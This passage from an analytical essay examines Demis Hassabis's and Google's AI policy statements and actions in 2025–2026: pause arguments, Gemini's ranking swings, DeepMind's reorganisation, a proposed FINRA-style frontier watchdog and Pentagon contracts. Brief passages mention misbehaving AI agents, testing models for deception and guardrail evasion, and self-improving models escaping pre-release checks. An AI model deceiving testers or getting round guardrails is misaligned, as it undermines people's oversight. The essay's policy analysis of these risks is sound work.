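The two risks are also connected. Hassabis suggested to Fridman that AI could give early warning of someone planning a biological or nuclear attack, but this works only if people can trust the AI doing the monitoring. He declined to estimate the probability that AI would destroy civilisation, saying only that it was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible, and that research on the risks needed perhaps ten times more effort. Declining is reasonable because experts disagree so widely, but it is a little odd given that he was willing to estimate a probability for AGI, which also depends on discoveries nobody has made.

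Hassabis told Levy that regulation must be "nimble", so it can change as research advances, and international, which he called the bigger problem. He had already said months earlier, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, a February interview from the Paris AI summit, that rules work only when most nations agree to them and that a race makes AI harder to keep safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for containing no enforceable commitments. When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, Hassabis again named international cooperation, but in the Windows Central headline it is the two risks that keep him up.

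Rules that are both nimble and international are hard to make, because treaties take years to negotiate and are difficult to amend. Countries could agree on an institution and let it update the details. Hassabis had called for a "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory funded by many countries, and in 2026 he proposed a watchdog for advanced AI. A joint laboratory could also slow the race he had warned about in Paris, in which Google was among the leaders.

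When a pause came up, Hassabis said he didn't think "today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk". Pichai had given a different reason in 2023, arguing that a pause couldn't work without governments, which would be true however dangerous AI became. Hassabis's reason is better because evidence can count against it, since it holds only while the systems remain too weak to pose such a risk.

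He also believes that delay does harm. He told Perrigo that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something like AI was coming to help with disease and climate change. That is a serious argument against stopping in 2025, especially for someone who has seen AlphaFold help biologists. Yet in the same interview he said that people should deal with the risks ahead of time, because waiting could be extremely dangerous. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 and international agreements take years, governments would have to prepare for a pause while the systems were still fairly harmless. In the answer that Windows Central quotes, Hassabis did not say what an AI system would have to do before he thought it was time to stop.

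## What Google and Hassabis did afterwards

In July 2026, thirteen months after his interview with Levy, Hassabis proposed a watchdog that could coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Three weeks later he gave up running Google DeepMind, whose next major model was badly late. Over the same period Google had taken the lead in AI and lost it, and had signed a contract for classified military work. These events are a better test of what he and Pichai told Levy than more interviews would be.

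### Gemini 3 and the delays of 2026

Google's recovery was clearest in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro beat nearly every other model on LMArena (now called Arena), a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Google had launched Bard with a waiting list, but it immediately put Gemini 3 into its app, which had more than 650 million monthly users.

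Google's lead lasted into early 2026. The next version of Gemini came first on an index that combined ten tests into one score, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by four points and cost less than half as much.

Google then fell behind. In May Pichai said that the next major model would arrive in June. Most people expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google kept releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models while OpenAI and Anthropic improved their best ones. In August the forecasting company FutureSearch found that Google's best models were roughly 15 points behind the leaders on the same index and outside the top 15.

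Caution is a poor explanation for Google's 2026 delay, though the company could plausibly have given it for a late product in 2023. Axios reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind contributed to the delay, and some of its best-known researchers were leaving. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Mills suggests that the extra time might look better given the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic were having with misbehaving AI agents, but she does not report that Google decided to hold the model back for safety.

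### The August 2026 reorganisation

On August 5 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had overseen the laboratory's research since the merger, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, so the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive.

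Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, says this formalised a shift Hassabis had already begun from management to AGI strategy and science. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. The headline of the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* describes him as "elevated", the word Google used for Jeff Dean's new role in 2023. Hassabis may well have wanted the change, but he gave up control of Google's most important AI product while it was behind, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news.

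Dean left Google after 27 years. He and three other prominent Google engineers and researchers founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet invested in it and agreed to supply computing power. Dean told the New York Times that, outside a public company, the team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest.

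A little over three years after the merger, Hassabis and Dean no longer held the jobs they had received in it, but Google had not split up the laboratory.

### Whether Google needs the best model

Two days after the reorganisation, Albergotti (2026) argued in the Semafor article *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* that the slump probably didn't matter. He put Google's best models six months behind on coding and thought the company might never lead in language models again. But he reasoned that most people only want a task done at a reasonable price, and Google already makes the phone software, browser, email and maps where they would ask for it. Running the most powerful models for billions of users would be "astronomically expensive", and there probably isn't enough computing power. So Google would use cheaper models in any case, and its users wouldn't care as long as the features worked.

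Gemini's user numbers support him. Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, about 300 million more than in November, even though Google spent much of that time falling in the rankings. This growth also supports Pichai's view that reaching people matters more than arriving first.

Albergotti's argument is weaker for customers who pay for quality. A software company choosing an AI agent to rewrite its code will notice if one model finishes the job and another doesn't. Cheap models also tend to benefit from the research behind expensive ones, so a lab whose expensive models fall behind may later have worse cheap models too. Albergotti is relaxed about the departures because Google has plenty of talented people, but some of them will want to work wherever the best models are.

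Google's managers evidently still wanted to lead. On September 30 they showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Bloomberg reported that some employees had found it lacking in internal tests, which Google denied. The testing company that runs the index was more impressed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. (That older model had scored 57 when it came out and scored only 30 by September, so results from different versions of the index can't be compared directly.)

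Four weeks later Google was first again, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which appeared less than twelve weeks after Albergotti wondered whether Google would ever lead again. Carbon was also second in coding, where Google had usually done badly. Its hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one, was 11%, compared with 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That low rate may matter more to Google than first place, because its chief executive worries about parents asking for Tylenol doses.

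Google lost its lead within three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), dated November 18, ranks Google's newest model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Ordinary users rank the models differently. In 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's ranking for the week to November 22, Gemini 4 models take the first three places and Claude Fable 5.2 is seventh. But Carbon leads Fable by only 24 points, 1,527 to 1,503. Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which a lead of d points gives an expected share of wins of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Fable's about 53% of the time. When the models act as agents, Fable comes first, Neon second and Carbon fourth, according to 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026).

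Within a year, Google went from first place to outside the top 15, back to first and then to third. Pichai told Levy that launching second wouldn't matter in the long run, and these swings make it hard to blame Google's troubles in 2026 on its late start in 2022. They also give him little reason to expect any Google lead to last.

### The watchdog Hassabis proposed

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, while he was still chief executive. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

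AI companies would provide most of the money for Hassabis's proposed watchdog. It would need a lot of money to hire first-rate engineers and buy enough computing power to test very large models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be in the majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

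Any model that scored above a threshold on a set of benchmarks would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its maker let people download it. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The maker of a frontier model would share it with the body up to 30 days before release, and testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around guardrails. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could offer it in the American market.

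The laboratories would initially help write the tests, which is a problem because a company can train a model to do well on questions it knows. Hassabis therefore proposes that the body eventually write its own secret tests and update all the tests perhaps every quarter. In 2025 he had told Levy that regulation should be nimble and international. Quarterly updates would make this plan fairly nimble, but it is much less international, since it begins with one country and he only hopes that others will follow.

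Hassabis provides for a slowdown in a single clause. If the situation were serious enough, the body's work could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide this, or on what evidence. The power to keep a model off the market wouldn't be enough to slow development, because a company could go on training a model it never released and use it inside its own laboratory to build the next one. Hassabis warns about AI systems that improve themselves, and a test before release would come too late to catch one already doing so. The body would need to inspect training as well.

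Open models are another gap. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous abilities. American companies might obey a ban on selling such a model, but a criminal could still download it from abroad.

Even so, the clause partly addresses Pichai's objection from 2023 that a pause couldn't work without governments. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking competition law, and each has reason to suspect the others of cheating. A body under government supervision could help with both problems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger version, a government agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration that could itself block unsafe models. Such an agency would depend less on the companies' money, though it might struggle to match their salaries.

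### Support for slowing down

Hassabis had told Levy that the systems of 2025 posed no existential risk. By July 2026 he was calling AI-driven cyber threats "warning shots". In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". A standards body would therefore protect AI companies from sudden government orders as well as protect the public from AI.

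On September 12, ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Amodei had called on the industry to let safety measures catch up. Hassabis replied on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Hassabis had changed his position, but his reasoning was consistent. His argument against a pause in 2025 depended on how dangerous the systems were, and he changed his mind once he thought they had become more dangerous. Sceptics could point out that a slowdown suits a company that is behind, as Google was that month, though Amodei's company was among the leaders and had asked for the same thing.

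However, Hassabis no longer set Google's schedule, and Google did not slow its releases. Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks. That is weak evidence about the pace of research, because Google must have begun work on these models well before September, and Neon was only slightly better than Carbon. Still, the release dates show no sign that Google had acted on the "correct" direction.

Google did take some precautions. Before release, it entered Argon in the US government's voluntary testing process, which resembles the first stage of Hassabis's plan. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access on October 13 in *Gemini 4 Argon*, about two weeks after the cybersecurity partners got the model. Carbon also went to selected users first, who had it by October 28, and then to the public on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). These delays gave defenders a little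 time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Neon, however, went to the public on launch day.

### Military work

Google's military contracts are a harder test of its claim to be responsible, because it had once made a specific promise about such work. In 2018 it was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Employees protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

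Google dropped that pledge in February 2025, four months before Levy's interview with Hassabis appeared. In a blog post about the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security.

On April 27, 2026, hundreds of employees asked Pichai in an open letter to refuse classified military work. "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a deal for such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's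 New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), and allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".

Google said it was proud to join other leading AI companies in supporting national security, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a spokesperson also said AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon contract includes both limits, but only as advice, and the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings, according to The Next Web.

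These limits are weak. Google has little chance of seeing what the Pentagon does with Gemini on a classified network, so it can hardly tell whether anyone is following the advice. The word "lawful" also leaves the government to interpret the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Hassabis had told Perrigo in 2025 that he wanted guardrails that even a highly capable AI could not move. He was talking about machines escaping control, but guardrails that a customer can ask to change fall far short of that standard.

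The best defence of Google's decision is that refusing would have changed little, since OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms. Pichai made the same argument in 2023 about a pause by one company. Refusing was also risky. Anthropic kept firm prohibitions in its Pentagon contract, and in February 2026 the Trump administration designated it a supply chain risk and blacklisted it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

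Yet Anthropic's case also weakens that defence. The Pentagon could punish one company for insisting on limits because others would work without those limits. If Google had asked for the same prohibitions, the government would have had fewer suppliers and more reason to compromise. Google could refuse more easily than most, as it earned its money elsewhere and $200 million was a trivial sum.

Google did turn down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. So it still distinguishes between building a particular weapon and selling a general model that the military may use for many things. This limit is much narrower than the one it set in 2018, and this time protest did not change its position. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed the letter and that the company's leaders "dug in".

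### AGI and jobs in Hassabis's 2026 statements

Hassabis became more emphatic about AGI in 2026, but no more precise. In May he said humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", the singularity being the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee the results. The Decoder called the remark widely debated. In July he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and in August he told his staff it was close.

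All of this fits the faster reading of his 2025 forecast, an even chance of AGI within five years. But "a few short years" is much harder to check than the probability he gave Levy. Assuming a constant yearly chance, AGI had about an 85% chance of not arriving between June 2025 and August 2026 on the faster reading, and about 92% on the slower one, an even chance within ten years. Its absence by August 2026 therefore does little to show which reading is right. Hassabis has at least kept his definition of AGI strict, still requiring all the cognitive capabilities of the brain in the July essay.

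Hassabis said less about work. In 2025 he had told Perrigo he should probably spend more time on how people would share the benefits of AGI. In the essay he asks what economic models would help everyone thrive once goods are plentiful, and what would give people purpose. He doesn't answer either question, saying technologists shouldn't settle them alone, and he never mentions jobs.

Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop, Dean's company, which aims to automate research. Hassabis had suggested to Perrigo that people would manage AI agents and leave them the mundane tasks, but research is some of the most skilled work there is. If the company succeeds, the researchers who build AI could face the same problem as the paralegals and junior programmers in Amodei's warning. The watchdog in Hassabis's plan would test models for cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, but he gives it no role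 in measuring the models' effect on employment.
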